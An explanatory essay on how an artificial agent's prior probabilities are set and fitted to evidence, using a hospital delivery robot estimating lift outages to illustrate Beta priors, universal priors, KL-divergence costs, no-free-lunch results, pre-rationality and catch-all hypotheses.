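# Fitting an artificial agent's prior probabilities to evidence about its environment

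## What a prior is and how an artificial agent comes to have one

In statistics and artificial intelligence, a prior is the set of probabilities a learner has before it receives any data of its own. An artificial agent is a program, sometimes with a body, that receives observations and chooses actions in response. It usually has to act on matters it has not yet had time to learn about, so its early behavior depends heavily on its prior. The designer sets the prior, sometimes by entering numbers directly and sometimes without noticing, by choosing a simulator or a collection of training text. Fitting a prior to evidence means making those starting probabilities agree with what people already know about the operating environment, meaning the place, people and systems among which the agent will run.

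### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The claims that matter most for a prior are hypotheses about the environment. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, treat each hypothesis as a possible world with probabilities for whatever the agent might observe there. Those probabilities supply the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood is easily confused with a credence in the hypothesis. Even if a broken lift makes a late delivery very probable, the lift need not be the probable cause when a delivery is late, because beds left in corridors also cause delays.

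Bayes' rule says how the pieces fit together:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here P(h) is the prior credence in hypothesis h, P(d | h) is the likelihood of the data d, and P(h | d) is the posterior, the credence in h after the agent has seen d. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses h′ and makes the posterior credences add up to 1. "Prior" is a relative term, because the posterior from one set of data serves as the prior for the next. The prior that matters to a designer is the one the agent has when it is first deployed.

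### A robot and a lift

Suppose a hospital has bought a robot to carry medicines and linen between floors. The robot can take the service lift or a long ramp in another wing. To plan its trips, it needs to know how often the lift is out of order, but on the first morning it hasn't made any yet. Its designer does have records from other hospitals, where lifts were out of order on 10 of 200 trips, or 5 per cent.

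The hypotheses are then all the possible outage rates p between 0 and 1. The usual way to spread credence over an unknown rate is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density (how concentrated the credence is around each rate) is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains a and b as pseudo-counts. For the robot, a is the number of imagined past trips on which the lift was out, and b is the number on which it worked. The mean is a/(a + b), and the distribution narrows as a + b grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, with the same density at every rate.

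The designer chooses Beta(1,19), which is equivalent to 20 imagined trips with one outage and has a mean of 5 per cent. The designer takes the mean from the other hospitals' records. Those records cover 200 trips, but the designer counts them as only 20, judging that a trip in another building is weaker evidence about this lift than a trip in the robot's own building.

To update the prior, the robot adds the counts it observes to the prior's two parameters. Suppose the lift is out on 6 of the robot's first 20 trips and works on the other 14. Then Beta(1,19) becomes Beta(1 + 6, 19 + 14), or Beta(7,33), with a mean of 7/40, or 17.5 per cent. This is halfway between the prior mean of 5 per cent and the observed rate of 30 per cent, because the prior's 20 imagined trips carry the same weight as the 20 real ones.

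The addition follows from Bayes' rule. The prior density is proportional to (1 − p)¹⁸ and the likelihood of the 20 trips to p⁶(1 − p)¹⁴. Their product is p⁶(1 − p)³², which is the shape of Beta(7,33). For example, the prior density at a rate of 5 per cent is about 244 times the density at 30 per cent. But the data are about 649 times as probable if the true rate is 30 per cent as they are if it is 5 per cent. So after the update, the density at 30 per cent is about 2.7 times the density at 5 per cent (649 divided by 244).

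### Four ways to acquire a prior

Beta(1,19) is a prior that somebody wrote down. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a live system that works this way at Naver Webtoon, a platform for online comics. The system shows people other readers' comments to encourage them to open a comic, and it must estimate how often people will click on a comment that has rarely or never been shown. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text, reads the comment and returns a score μ that represents a click rate. The system then sets a to 1 + 40μ and b to 1 + 40(1 − μ), rounding where necessary, so a comment with a score of 0.20 starts at Beta(9,33).

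A written-in prior matters while data are scarce, but it may not help afterwards. Lee and Kang compared two such priors with the flat Beta(1,1) in a four-week test in spring 2026, with about 595,000 users in each group. The first prior adjusted the scores for differences in how men and women respond to a comment's tone and phrasing. The second favoured comments that convey what is distinctive about a comic. On comments with 10 to 49 earlier showings, the first raised the click rate by 9.5 per cent and the second by 7.8 per cent. Over all showings, the first raised it by a statistically insignificant 1.5 per cent, and the second lowered it by 5.7 per cent.

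Designers can also give an agent a prior about which conduct its environment rewards. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that must choose between finishing a task and observing a rule, and give it a Beta prior over how often its environment rewards each. In their model, an absolute prohibition is the limit of an increasingly strong prior, and no experience can shift it. Such a prohibition can protect a deployment that a single violation would end, but it does harm if the designer got the rule wrong, because the agent can never discover the mistake.

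*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that came to behave as though the distribution of their training tasks were their prior, although nobody had programmed it into them. At the start of each 20-step episode, the experimenters drew a hidden quantity, such as the payout rates of two slot machines, from a distribution they had fixed in advance. The network saw only the observations and winnings. Over many episodes, training favoured whatever behaviour predicted well or earned the most. For all 14 tasks, one can calculate what an ideal Bayesian with the right prior would do, and the trained networks did almost exactly that.

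If the result carries over to the robot, then practice in simulated buildings whose outage rates come from Beta(1,19) has the same effect as writing Beta(1,19) into its code. And if the simulator's programmer never thought to include lift breakdowns, the robot acquires a prior on which lifts always work, although no one chose that prior. It is less clear how far the result carries over, because Mikulik and colleagues chose small tasks so that they could calculate the ideal answer, and a simulated hospital is a larger task.

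A network's architecture and training data can also set a prior, even when no one has specified a range of practice tasks. Architecture limits what an agent can learn while it is working. A network with no memory of earlier trips will never adjust its estimate of the lift's outage rate, whatever happens. The effect of training data is clearest in language models, which get expectations about lifts, fridges and much else from text that people wrote for other purposes. Those expectations may suit an environment in general and still be wrong about its details, as *EvoBelief* (2026) reports of language-model agents in its simulated households. They also do not come with explicit values of a and b. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses a model whose entire training corpus the experimenters wrote themselves, so that they would know its prior.

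The remaining way to give an agent a prior is to state it in the agent's instructions. An operator might tell the robot that the service lift fails on about one trip in twenty. Lee and Kang do this too, with a prompt telling the language model to expect scores between 0.10 and 0.30 for a typical comment. The actual click rate in the group with the flat prior was 1.8 per cent, so the stated expectations, if read literally as click rates, were roughly five to seventeen times too high. Lee and Kang do not claim that the scores are calibrated probabilities, and their system can tolerate the error because it mainly ranks comments against one another. The robot, however, has to weigh the lift against the ramp, and an outage rate ten times too high could make it take the ramp all day. "One trip in twenty" also gives only a mean, without specifying whether the robot should treat it as 20 imagined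 trips or as 2,000.

### Universal, environment-specific and problem-specific priors

Priors also differ in how much of the world they cover. A universal prior gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, and more to simpler ones. The standard example is due to Ray Solomonoff, who measured simplicity by the length of computer programs. A program of n bits that could generate the agent's observations gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. On such a prior, "the lift always works" starts well ahead of "the lift is out on Tuesday mornings for maintenance", and it does so before anyone has looked at a maintenance record. (No computer can calculate this prior exactly, and it depends on the choice of programming language.)

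An environment-specific prior is based on evidence about one operating environment or a known range of them. Beta(1,19) is an example, based on evidence about a range of hospitals.

A problem-specific prior fits the structure of one kind of task, wherever that task occurs. Russo and colleagues give the example of a seller who must choose which of six products to offer without knowing how each affects demand for the others. They set the prior variance at 1 for the effect of a product's own qualities on its sales and at 0.2 for the effect of any one other product. This reflects the assumption that a product's own qualities usually matter most. The prior doesn't draw on sales records from any particular shop, so it would suit a bakery or a bookshop.

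In practice, a single prior often mixes the two. The robot's designer assumes that the lift has a single steady outage rate and that trips are independent given that rate. Those assumptions are about the kind of problem, while the numbers 1 and 19 are about hospitals. Evidence could show that either part is wrong without showing that the other is.

### Whose uncertainty a prior expresses

The robot's designer also has beliefs about the lift, which may differ from the robot's prior. Ortega and Braun's construction makes the two match. Their designer assumes that the environment comes from a set of possible environments, with probability P(m) for each member m, and the agent starts with those same probabilities as its weights. (If the designer knew which environment was coming, she could tailor the agent to it.) *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) similarly lists uncertainty about the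 environment among the considerations that shape an agent's design, along with the agent's reward function and computing limits.

*A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (2026), a paper on planning experiments, distinguishes the prior of the person who designs an experiment from the prior of the person who will learn from it. In one of its examples, a teacher wants the experiment that will teach a student the most. The teacher already knows the answer, and so has to take the student's prior into account.

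Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, explicitly ask whose uncertainty a prior expresses, and they take it to be the designer's. Their formal model assigns probabilities to how the environment responds to actions, what state it is in when the agent arrives, and what the designer wants. Writers commonly take such probabilities to be the agent's. The same three authors did so eight months earlier in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), where they treated the environment as random because the agent does not know it.

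They argue that a prior installed by the designer is a component of the algorithm and helps produce the agent's behaviour. The prior is therefore part of the design being evaluated, and it makes little sense to judge a design by the standard of one of its own parts. They would instead judge the agent by the beliefs of the designer or some third party.

I̶t is easy to see the force of this with the robot.

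Suppose that a careless designer installs a prior on which the lift almost never fails. The robot's plans, which always rely on the lift, are excellent when averaged over that prior. The same plans may look reckless when averaged over the beliefs of the hospital's lift engineer, who knows the age of the motor. Any agent that calculates correctly will choose plans that score best under its own prior, so that score can't show whether the prior was a good one.

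Marklund and colleagues make the argument in order to analyze catastrophic outcomes, but it does not depend on the stakes. It also does not settle which prior to install. If the robot can calculate without limit and is judged by the designer's beliefs, no prior does better than a copy of those beliefs. Real robots have limited computers, which is one reason to install a different prior. If the designer does install her own beliefs, judging the robot by them is circular again, so the third party becomes necessary.

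### Not knowing and not having written down

Marklund and colleagues trace the designer's uncertainty to two sources. The first is empirical uncertainty, a term they take from Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, which is a lack of knowledge about the environment. For example, the designer cannot discover the lift's outage rate just by thinking harder. The second is specification uncertainty, which she has when she could write a correct description of the environment as a computer program but has not yet put in the time and effort. For example, the facilities office has drawings of the hospital's floor plan, and somebody could code every door and ramp into the robot's map in a few weeks. Until somebody does, the designer is in effect uncertain which of a great many possible maps is right, and that uncertainty also gives rise to a probability distribution.

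Empirical and specification uncertainty call for different remedies. More trips or more records reduce empirical uncertainty about the lift. Work such as consulting the building's drawings reduces specification uncertainty about the floor plan. When those drawings are readily available, it would be unreasonable to give the robot a vague prior over door locations and let it find the doors by collision.

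The distinction also affects what an evaluation measures. Marklund and colleagues define performance as an average over both kinds of uncertainty, from the standpoint of a designer who has not yet begun deliberating. Their measure therefore rates the process of designing the agent, and a particular finished agent may perform better or worse than that average.

They classify all uncertainty about what the designer wants under specification, on the substantial assumption that people could in principle spell out their own preferences given enough time. A ward sister may have no settled view on whether late linen is worse than a blocked corridor until the robot has caused both, and in that case more time to think beforehand would not have let her specify a preference.

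## Deciding whether to fit the prior to the environment

If a robot should be judged by the beliefs of its designer or some better-informed third party, the obvious policy is to build those beliefs into its prior. Another policy is to give every agent the same very broad prior and let it learn the rest from experience. Some critics think it is a mistake to tune a prior to past data at all. The choice depends largely on how much harm a badly fitted prior does.

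### What a mismatched prior costs

Log loss, a common measure of a probabilistic forecast, is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A robot with a credence of 5 per cent that the lift is out of order loses 0.05 nats if the lift works and 3.0 nats if it doesn't. Losses add up over trips, and the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the total loss is −ln of the probability that the agent gave to the whole sequence at the outset. Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), uses this identity to compare predictors. The identity also shows how much a mismatched prior adds to the loss.

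Suppose that nature draws environment i with probability pᵢ, while the agent's prior gives it qᵢ. Write μᵢ(x) for the probability of the data x in environment i. An agent with the right prior gives the data the probability P(x) = Σ pᵢμᵢ(x), and the mismatched agent gives them Q(x) = Σ qᵢμᵢ(x). The mismatched agent's extra loss is ln(P(x)/Q(x)). On average, this cannot exceed the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

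KL(p,q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

To see why, suppose both agents had to forecast the environment and the data together. They would give the pair the probabilities pᵢμᵢ(x) and qᵢμᵢ(x). The ratio of these is pᵢ/qᵢ whatever the data, because the agents agree about what each environment would produce, so the expected extra loss on the pair is exactly KL(p,q). This is the sum of the expected extra loss on the data and the expected extra loss on forecasting the environment after seeing the data. The second term can't be negative, because no forecast does better on average than the correct posterior. The expected extra loss on the data is therefore at most KL(p,q), and it approaches KL(p,q) if the data eventually reveal which environment the agent is in.

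Suppose that nine hospitals in ten have a sound lift and one in ten has a worn lift, so that p = (0.9, 0.1). For a robot with a 50–50 prior, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. For a robot with the prior (0.999, 0.001), it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.001), which is also 0.37 nats. A designer who replaces the first prior with the second therefore gains almost nothing on average, even though the change is in the right direction.

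The two robots fall behind a well-fitted one in different hospitals. After enough trips to identify the lift, the 50–50 robot is 0.59 nats behind the well-fitted robot in a sound hospital and 1.6 nats ahead in a worn one. The overconfident robot is 0.1 nats ahead in a sound hospital and 4.6 nats behind in a worn one. Anyone who cares more about performance in worn hospitals than about average performance will prefer the 50–50 prior.

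The robot can expect to lose at most 0.37 nats over its whole working life, less than the 0.69 nats lost by guessing the result of a single coin flip. Total log loss with two hypotheses is therefore a weak reason to fit the prior. The case is stronger where there are many hypotheses, since the divergence can then be large, and where early mistakes have serious consequences. Log loss treats wrong forecasts about linen and urgent medicine alike, although mistakes about medicine matter more in a hospital.

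### One prior for every agent

The rival policy is to install a universal prior and let the agent learn the particulars of the hospital from experience. Another short argument makes this policy appealing. The probability that such a prior gives to any data x is a weighted sum of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to x, so it is at least w × μ(x), where μ is the true hypothesis and w is its weight. Taking −ln of both sides shows that the agent's total loss is at most ln(1/w) more than that of an agent that knew the truth from the start. Sterkenburg proves this for every possible sequence of data, without assuming anything about how nature draws environments.

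If the prior gives the true hypothesis a weight of 1 in 1,000, the extra loss is at most 6.9 nats. If a 100-bit program describes the environment, Solomonoff's weighting limits the extra loss to 100 ln 2, or about 69 nats, which is the loss from assigning even odds to each of 100 coin flips. A designer who adopts this policy doesn't need records from other hospitals or an opinion about how much those hospitals resemble this one.

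Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff's prior can deal with any problem of inductive inference. They even hold that the problem of formalizing optimal inference is arguably solved.

But 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text, and a program that described a hospital's lifts, beds and porters in useful detail would be far longer. For a 1,000-byte program, the bound is about 5,500 nats, the same loss as from guessing 8,000 coin flips. A robot that makes 40 trips a day and predicts the lift on each could guess for 200 days and still be within the bound, though it might well do better.

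Background knowledge can reduce this loss. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any inference problem can be converted into predicting how a sequence continues, so the designer can put records from other hospitals at the front of the sequence, before the robot's first trip. (Alternatively, the designer can measure program length on a machine that already has the records in memory, which shortens programs that use them.) If a single 100-bit program accounts for both the records and the robot's trips, the 69 nats cover both together. On average, predicting the records uses up some of that allowance before the robot has carried anything.

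However, a universal prior becomes environment-specific once a designer updates it on hospital records. For a designer who has records, the two policies differ less than they first appear to, because both fit the prior to evidence. One starts from every computable hypothesis, and the other from a list that people chose.

### Objections to the universal prior

The prior depends on the choice of programming language. If a language had a single instruction for "the lift works until Friday and fails ever after", the corresponding prior would favour that hypothesis over a lift that always works. Defenders reply that any universal language can run an interpreter for any other, so program lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits and the predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. Sterkenburg points out that this fixed number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages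 chosen. Long-run convergence gives a hospital little assurance that the robot will predict well in its first month.

Another problem is that no computer can run the prior. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable predictor can succeed in every computable environment. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can calculate the predictor's probabilities at each step and output an outcome to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor has a logarithmic loss of at least 0.69 nats at every step, while using the generating program to predict the sequence gives no loss.

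Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin used a weaker requirement, that a computer can approximate the prior's values from below. The prior meets this requirement, but its predictions do not, because each prediction is a ratio of two such values. A computer can still approach the right prediction in the limit, but its latest approximation may be no better than the one before.

Defenders answer that an unattainable ideal can still be useful, and that practical methods can approximate it by limiting the number of computing steps. The philosopher Sven Neth has argued that this answer is hard to reconcile with the reply about languages. As Sterkenburg relates the dilemma, computable approximations to different universal priors may not converge on the same predictions, so defenders who rely on approximations can't also say that the choice of language eventually stops affecting predictions.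 If they insist on convergence instead, they are left with a prior that no robot can use.

Sterkenburg's assessment is, if anything, harsher. For any computable method, one can choose a language and a cap on computation that make it count as an approximation to the universal prior. The advice to approximate that prior therefore excludes no computable method, and no approximation keeps the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He also doubts that the preference for simplicity matters much, because the bound follows from giving every hypothesis some weight, however the weight is divided.

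Simplicity may still be a good default. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who sampled a neural network's parameters at random and found that the network favoured functions with short descriptions, as measured by a common compression algorithm. If real data are usually simple in the same way, that would help explain why such networks generalize well. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant, but he thinks it identifies one particular bias that suits some data and not others. That seems right, and it means the network's bias needs to be checked against the environment like any other prior.

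The inequality still holds, because it applies to any list of hypotheses, including lists that a computer can handle. A designer can give 90 per cent of the weight to a fitted prior and 10 per cent to a broad, computable alternative. The mixture then loses at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, more than the fitted prior alone, and at most ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats, more than the broad one alone. These guarantees apply only to prediction. An agent that chooses what it observes can fail permanently under some universal priors.

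### Beliefs, frequencies and overfitting

A designer might accept that the prior should reflect the environment but still object to matching it to past frequencies. Cognitive scientists have often treated such a match as an ideal. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* describes it as a condition for optimality and reviews an experiment in which people compared the orientations of visual patterns. When the patterns were hard to see, people's judgements leaned toward the horizontal and vertical. The prior implied by these judgements matched the distribution of orientations in a collection of photographs. *The role of priors in Bayesian models of perception* argues that, in general, using knowledge of the world's regularities gives better estimates than a noisy measurement alone, unless those regularities differ systematically from the current situation.

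Feldman (2013), in *Tuning Your Priors to the World*, rejects the ideal. He argues that it confuses belief with frequency. That the lift was out on 10 of 200 trips elsewhere is a fact about those trips, whereas the robot's credence expresses what it has reason to expect from this lift. He also argues that matching the past exactly overfits, meaning that it builds the accidents of one sample into the prior. His recommendation is for a more entropic prior, one that spreads its credence more widely, when the environment is uncertain. (Entropy is −Σ p ln p. For two hypotheses, it is 0.33 nats at 90–10 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 50–50.)

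A designer with data can work out how much this matters. Suppose the figure of nine sound lifts in ten comes from a survey of ten hospitals. If the designer started with a flat Beta(1,1) prior over the share of sound lifts, she should now expect the next lift to be sound with probability 10/12, or 83 per cent. By her own estimate, the robot would lose at most 0.02 nats on average if she installed the raw 90 per cent, and up to 0.24 nats if she ignored the survey and installed 50–50. With 90 sound lifts in 100 hospitals, the proper figure is 89 per cent, and the robot would lose less than 0.001 nats from using the raw frequency.

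So overfitting does little harm here, and good data nearly eliminate it, except when all ten lifts in the survey are sound. The raw frequency then gives worn lifts a probability of zero, which makes the divergence unbounded, and the robot would never conclude that its lift was worn, however often it broke down.

Feldman's point about belief and frequency holds up better, but it is not an objection to fitting itself. The p in KL(p,q) can be the designer's considered credence rather than a tally from old records. The robot's prior already reflects this difference, since Beta(1,19) is much more spread out than Beta(10,190), which would count every recorded trip in full. More records won't remove every doubt about how well the past applies. If the hospital is about to replace the lift motor, a thousand more trips on the old one would not justify a narrower prior. Limiting overconfidence therefore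 matters even when the designer has excellent data.

In *Examining the relationship between environmental distributions and belief*, Leon Villagra, Castillo and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's beliefs follow Feldman's prescription. They asked 120 people to say aloud random examples of everyday quantities, such as cake baking times and film lengths. In six of eight domains, the answers were more entropic than the real distribution. The researchers take this as initial evidence for Feldman's argument, but it is weak evidence about what a designer should do. People may be spreading their beliefs wisely, or they may just be imprecise, and producing random examples might itself add some spread.

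The designer may also replace a good prior with a worse one. Pruss (2014) supposes that natural selection or God has tuned human reasoning to a world like ours, so that people reason as if from good priors that nobody has written down. Someone who switches to an explicit best guess may lose the information in those priors. Similarly, a robot that had practised at length in a realistic simulator might have expectations closer to the truth than any numbers the designer could write, and installing those numbers would then make the robot's expectations less accurate.

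### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

In their best-known form, the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning show that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when averaged uniformly over every possible environment. This can seem to make the choice of whether to fit the prior pointless. For the lift, a uniform average gives equal weight to every possible sequence of 21 trips, with each trip marked "works" or "out". Whatever happened on the first 20 trips, exactly one sequence continues with "works" and exactly one with "out", so no rule for predicting the twenty-first trip does better than a coin toss.

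Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. This favours fitting the prior to the environment, because if no prior is good everywhere, there is more reason to pick one that is good where the robot will work.

Some priors are still better than others in a hospital. Equal weight on every sequence is itself a prior, and a very odd one, because after 20 trips without a fault, or after 20,000, it still puts the chance of a breakdown on the next trip at 50 per cent. Beta(1,1) is also uniform, but over outage rates, so after the same 20 trips it gives the lift a 21/22 chance of working, or about 95 per cent. The designer has plenty of evidence that lifts have fairly steady outage rates, and none that each trip has an independent 50 per cent chance of a breakdown. The theorems have force against someone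 who claims to know nothing about the environment, but the designer can point to this evidence.

The no-free-lunch theorems also don't contradict the ln(1/w) bound, which compares the agent only with the hypotheses to which it gives weight. On a sequence with no pattern, all of those hypotheses may predict badly, and the agent may predict badly too while doing almost no worse than they do. Sterkenburg adds that a precise theorem depends on how successful learning is defined, and that free lunches do exist under a weak enough definition.

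### Learning where a prior came from

Fitting also affects what an agent should make of its own prior if it finds out how it got it. The economist Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considers someone with a strong conviction that fleas sing, who learns that an experimenter adjusted people's brains to give them odd beliefs. It seems irrational to keep the conviction. Hanson turns this into a condition that he calls pre-rationality. He imagines that an agent has a pre-prior r, the credences it would have had before knowing which prior it would receive. For any event E, the condition is:

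r(E | the agent receives prior p) = p(E)

In other words, a prior should agree with what one would believe on learning that one had been given it. So if r gives E the same probability whichever of two priors the agent receives, the two priors must also give E the same probability as each other. Priors may differ only where their differences track differences in the world. Hanson's main example is a gene for optimism. Children do not inherit such a gene more often in situations that warrant optimism, so a woman who accepts the laws of inheritance has no good reason to be more optimistic than her sister merely because she has the gene.

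Wei Dai, a critic of the idea, gave the example of a robot whose programmer flips a coin to decide whether the robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The flip carries no information about other coins, so the pre-prior should give heads the same probability in both cases. The robot's actual prior therefore fails the condition either way.

The condition gives the designer of the delivery robot another reason to fit the prior. If the designer derived Beta(1,19) from records, and would have chosen Beta(2,18) had the outage rate in them been twice as high, the robot could learn all this and have no reason to revise its probabilities. If 1 and 19 were instead software defaults, they would have been the same in a hospital with lifts that failed often, so the prior could meet the condition only by luck.

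Abram Demski, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agrees that something is wrong with the coin-flip robot but doubts that the condition explains what. The robot breaks no law of probability, and the condition does not specify how it should repair its beliefs. Hanson allows that an agent must first update on background information about its origins but, as Demski complains, does not explain how. An actual agent also has no pre-prior, so it is unclear why it should follow a rule about pre-priors.

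Hanson replied that he was adding one constraint to a growing collection, and that it was too much to ask for a recipe for becoming fully rational from any starting point. Demski thought this missed the narrower question of what to tell a robot that is already coherent in the ordinary sense. The matter has had little scrutiny since. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson counted 17 citations of his paper in twelve years.

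Demski's doubts are less troubling for a designer than for the robot, because she can correct the prior before switching the robot on, and her own beliefs can serve as the pre-prior. She might also prepare the robot for later damage. Demski imagines a robot that can restore its beliefs when it finds evidence that cosmic rays have altered them. But pre-rationality is only a form of consistency. If the designer wrongly believes that other hospitals resemble this one, a prior based on their records can be pre-rational given her beliefs and still be badly wrong.

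### The designer's own prior

The designer counted 200 trips as 20 because of her beliefs about how much hospital lifts have in common, not because of anything in the records. If she had evidence for those beliefs, she needed earlier beliefs to interpret it. Fitting the robot's prior to evidence thus seems to move the problem of choosing a prior from the robot to her.

One could hope to stop the regress by saying that the right priors are the ones that lead to the truth. *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, a philosophical blog post from 2008, tries this. Taken literally, the proposal makes the ideal prior one that gives probability 1 to every truth, which confuses being rational with being well informed. But that confusion doesn't matter to a hospital that wants its robot to know the floor plan, whether or not such knowledge counts as rationality. The post then considers priors that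 would still lead to the truth if things had turned out otherwise. On its account, however, the ways things could have turned out are just the ways to which our own priors give significant probability. The account therefore still depends on our priors, and the post's author admits that he would be happy to do better.

Feldman's later paper, *What Are the “True” Statistics of the Environment?* (2017), reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Observers who condition on different information will have different probabilities, and no general procedure can determine which of them is right. The designer has records from other buildings and the lift engineer knows the age of the motor, but neither can look up the true p and compare the robot's q with it. On the usual Bayesian view, as Sterkenburg describes it, one has to accept that inference is justified relative to a prior that has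 no absolute justification.

How much harm the regress does depends on the weight given to the evidence. Suppose one designer starts from Beta(1,1), with a mean outage rate of 50 per cent, and another from Beta(1,99), with a mean of 1 per cent. If both treat the 200 recorded trips as trips on the robot's own lift, they end up at 5.4 and 3.7 per cent, and their starting points hardly matter. If both count those trips as only 20, with one outage, they end up at 9.1 and 1.7 per cent. The discount preserves more of their original disagreement, and they can't tell from a pooled total of 10 outages in 200 trips whether it is right. To find out, they would need separate records from several hospitals, showing how much one lift differs from another.

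## Choosing which hypotheses get any probability

A designer needs a list of hypotheses before she can decide how probable each one is. Any hypothesis she leaves off the list gets a prior probability of zero. Usually nobody sets that zero explicitly, and she may not have thought of the hypothesis at all.

Data cannot restore an omitted hypothesis, because Bayes' rule multiplies each prior credence by a likelihood, and zero times any likelihood is zero. If every hypothesis on the list gives the observed data a probability of zero, the denominator is also zero and the rule yields no posterior. A robot whose only hypothesis is that the lift never fails would have no posterior after the first breakdown.

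Beta(1,19) also gives zero probability to an outage rate of exactly 30 per cent, because a single point has no width. But it gives some probability to every interval around 30 per cent, which is enough for the robot to learn the rate as closely as it needs to.

### Learning when the truth is missing

Suppose the designer replaces Beta(1,19) with a prior under which the lift is out of order on 2, 5 or 10 per cent of trips, each with probability one third. The lift is badly worn, however, and the true rate is 30 per cent. As before, it is out on 6 of the robot's first 20 trips.

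These data are about 30 times as probable at an outage rate of 10 per cent as at 5 per cent, and about 4,700 times as probable as at 2 per cent. The robot is therefore 97 per cent sure that the rate is 10 per cent. After 12 outages in 40 trips, it is 99.9 per cent sure.

The robot's arithmetic is correct, but its credences only compare the three hypotheses on its list with one another. They would be the same if all three fitted the data a thousand times worse. A credence of 97 per cent in a rate of 10 per cent means that 10 per cent is a much better hypothesis than 5 or 2 per cent.

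Under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner that gives the truth no probability settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this general result to the statistician R. H. Berk's 1966 work and to later proofs. For the lift, the divergence is the average extra log loss per trip from predicting with the wrong rate. It is 0.15 nats for 10 per cent, 0.32 for 5 per cent and 0.58 for 2 per cent. Each further trip therefore multiplies the odds of 10 per cent against 5 per cent by about 1.2 on average, and the robot grows steadily more certain that the rate is 10 per cent, which is false.

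Such a loss has no upper limit, unlike the 0.37 nats that a robot could expect to lose by misjudging how common worn lifts are. The robot with three rates loses 0.15 nats on every trip, or about 6 nats a day at 40 trips a day, for as long as it works. Similarly, Jewson writes that in statistical models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of misspecification generally does not.

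### Adding a catch-all hypothesis

The obvious remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". To apply Bayes' rule, the designer must also specify how probable observations such as 6 outages in 20 trips would be under this catch-all hypothesis. For the lift, the designer can use a flat distribution over all outage rates, give it a weight of 1 per cent, and divide the other 99 per cent equally among the three specific rates.

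The table follows two robots through the same trips, one with the catch-all and one without it.

| Outages and trips so far | Credence in the catch-all | Expected outage rate with the catch-all | Expected outage rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| 6 in 20 | 14% | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| 12 in 40 | 72% | 25% | 10% |
| 18 in 60 | 98% | 30% | 10% |

The catch-all's probability rises slowly at first because it is spread over every rate, including rates like 80 per cent that fit the data very badly. After 20 trips, the data are only about 16 times as probable under the catch-all as they are on average under the three specific rates, which is not enough to overcome starting odds of 99 to 1 against it. After 40 trips they are 250 times as probable, which is enough.

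If the ramp is the better route whenever the chance of an outage is above 20 per cent, the robot with the catch-all hypothesis switches to the ramp between the twentieth and fortieth trips. The other robot never switches, because no data can raise its estimate of the outage rate above 10 per cent.

This protection costs very little. If one of the three specific rates is correct, the catch-all adds at most ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, to the robot's total log loss. It also loses credence when the robot doesn't need it. After 2 outages in 20 trips, the catch-all's weight falls from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The exact starting weight matters less than one might expect. With a weight of 0.1 per cent, the catch-all would need about 15 more trips to reach the same credence, which is less than half a day's work. The difference between 0.1 per cent and zero is far more important than the difference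 between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. (How much weight to give a vague prior alongside a strong one is partly a question of how quickly the robot should abandon the strong one.)

### When the catch-all is wrong too

A catch-all cannot cover possibilities excluded by assumptions it shares with the hypotheses it backs up. The flat distribution covers every outage rate, but like Beta(1,19), it assumes that the rate is steady. If the lift is always out on Tuesday mornings for maintenance and otherwise always works, a robot that makes equal numbers of trips each morning and afternoon of the week will find it out on one trip in 14. With either prior, the robot will become very sure of an outage rate of about 7 per cent and will apply that rate to Tuesday mornings and Friday afternoons alike.

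Other learners in the building are particularly hard to include in the prior. A second delivery robot might change how it uses the lift in response to what the first one does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that a Bayesian agent learns to predict other agents if its prior gives their policies positive probability, a condition known as a grain of truth. The condition is difficult to satisfy when each agent's policy depends on its expectations about the others. Leike constructs a class of policies large enough to satisfy it, but a computer can only approach that class in the limit.

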